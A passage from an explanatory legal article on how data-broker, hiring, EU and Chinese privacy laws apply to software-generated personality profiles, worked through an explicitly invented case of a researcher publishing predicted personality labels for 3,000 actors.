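California's Delete Act fills some of that gap for data brokers. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website. Since 1 August, brokers have had to process these requests and check for new ones at least every 45 days. Deletion should cover inferences but not public records, because inferences count as personal information. For example, a broker would have to delete the label "conscientious" from a Californian's file but could keep the public record of her company directorship. The law doesn't cover individuals, universities, or companies too small to fall under the Consumer Privacy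 Act.

### Hiring rules

Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age or disability, but not by personality. Weight is also mostly unprotected, except in places such as Michigan and New York City. An American employer may therefore reject Ilse for seeming careless, and her best claim would be that the software disadvantages a protected group. Federal agencies are retreating from such claims, but since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers that they use it.

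Other rules concern procedure. Illinois requires consent before an employer uses AI to analyse a video interview, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Neither law requires evidence that the software measures what its vendor says it does.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 may be more useful. It applies when an outside company compiles a report on an applicant's character or personal characteristics for an employer. The employer needs written permission and has to show the applicant the report before rejecting her. She can dispute errors, and the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate. These requirements don't apply to an employer that runs the software itself.

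In the EU, Ilse could rely on a right not to face important decisions made entirely by software. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a bank draws strongly on it (C-634/21). The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells personality scores to employers who draw strongly on them.

### China

Article 27 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets others use information that a person has publicly disclosed, or that someone else has lawfully disclosed, within a reasonable scope unless the person refuses. A use that has a major effect on the person's rights and interests requires consent. A student named in a university's articles about competition winners could cite Article 27 to refuse further use.

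The law also defines sensitive information by the harm its misuse could easily cause, and gives examples such as biometrics, religion, health and location tracking. Because the list is open, a damaging personality profile could in principle qualify. This definition avoids part of the problem Solove describes, but companies have to guess what a court or regulator will consider harmful.

### A table of 3,000 actors

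In an invented example, Linnea Vosskamp, a psychologist at a university in the EU, studies whether casting follows facial stereotypes. She runs software on the portraits of 3,000 living actors and posts a table with each actor's name, predicted personality type, birth year, home region and weight. One of the actors, Tomas Reuvik, finds that the table lists him as an introvert who weighs 94 kilograms.

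The AI Act hardly affects her. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and its ban on biometric categorisation doesn't cover personality anyway. If a company turned her table into casting software, it would have to follow the rules on high-risk systems from December 2027.

The GDPR applies even though the facts come from public sources. Because she works in the EU, it protects all 3,000 actors, including the Americans. She needs a legal basis, probably her university's public task or a legitimate interest. She also has to tell the actors about the table, at the latest when she publishes it. Research is exempt from this duty when informing people would take disproportionate effort, but most actors have agents with public addresses, so her case for this exemption looks weak.

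Some of the columns may contain special category data:

| Entry | Special category data? | What Reuvik can do if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | No | Have it corrected, with a document as proof |
| Home region | Possibly, if it points to ethnic origin | Have it corrected |
| Weight | Possibly, as information about health | Have it corrected or dated |
| Personality type | No | Object to it, or add a statement of his own |

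If Reuvik gave his weight on his own casting page, he made it public himself. If a fan estimated it instead, Vosskamp would need another exception, such as the one for research.

That exception requires safeguards, which makes the table hard to defend, because she can test her theory about casting without publishing each actor's label. Replacing the names with numbers would help only a little. If the actors were spread evenly over 60 birth years, 20 regions and ten weight bands, there would be 12,000 possible combinations for 3,000 actors, and about 78% of the actors would have a combination that no other actor shared. Anyone with an encyclopaedia could then restore most of the names. She would do better to publish averages and give the full table only to researchers who agree not to pass it on.

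Her strongest defence is academic freedom. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including academic expression. Some exempt academic work from many of the duties above, so the outcome could differ between EU countries. The Finnish tax case suggests that this defence covers her findings better than it covers the complete list.

If Vosskamp worked at an American university, Reuvik could do much less. State privacy laws mostly apply to companies, and the decision on actors' ages suggests that a court would protect her right to publish true facts. The Illinois law could apply if she scanned Illinois residents' faces in Illinois without a release, but not if she copied fans' votes from a website, even though the resulting table might look the same.

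### When a label is false

Suppose Reuvik is in fact outgoing and weighs 81 kilograms. An error about his weight would be easy to fix, because the GDPR gives him a right to have inaccurate data corrected and a doctor's note would prove what he weighs.

Proving that he is not an introvert is harder. He could take the official test, but about a third of people get a different type within a month, so Vosskamp could reasonably doubt the result. She could also reply that the entry accurately records what her software predicted. A 2017 Court of Justice ruling about an accountancy exam (C-434/16) gives that view some support. The court held that exam answers are personal data, but that candidates can't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the record, and a record of candidates' answers is accurate if it shows what they wrote.

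By the same reasoning, the column heading matters. "Type predicted from a photograph" may be accurate even if the man is nothing like the prediction, while "personality type" is a claim about the man himself. Reuvik can ask her to change the heading or add a statement that he disputes the label. Goldenfein similarly argues, more broadly, that the law should challenge the idea that computation reveals who people really are, as well as deal with bias and ban some uses.

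Reuvik can get the label removed without proving it false. He can object to the processing, and Vosskamp must then stop unless she has compelling reasons or needs the data for a public task. He can also ask for erasure. She can refuse on research grounds only if deletion would seriously impair the research, and removing one row in 3,000 would not. He can take either request to the data protection authority or to court, subject to any national exemption for academic work. She would also have to tell the people she gave the table to about any correction or deletion, if feasible, but she may not know who downloaded it.

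Compensation is possible but uncertain. The Austrian postal service once used software to estimate which political parties people were likely to support. One man, who had not consented, was upset to learn that it had linked him with a certain party, and sued for €1,000. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that he had to show he had suffered damage, not just that the law had been broken, but that the damage did not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness (C-300/21). Reuvik would also have to show damage. If he found out that a director had turned him down because of the table, he would have a good claim.

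In the United States he might try suing for defamation, but he would need a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation. Calling someone an introvert is closer to an opinion and would do little damage. As a well-known actor, he would also have to show that Vosskamp knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A warning beside the table that the labels are only predictions would make that harder to prove, even if everyone who copied the table left the warning out.
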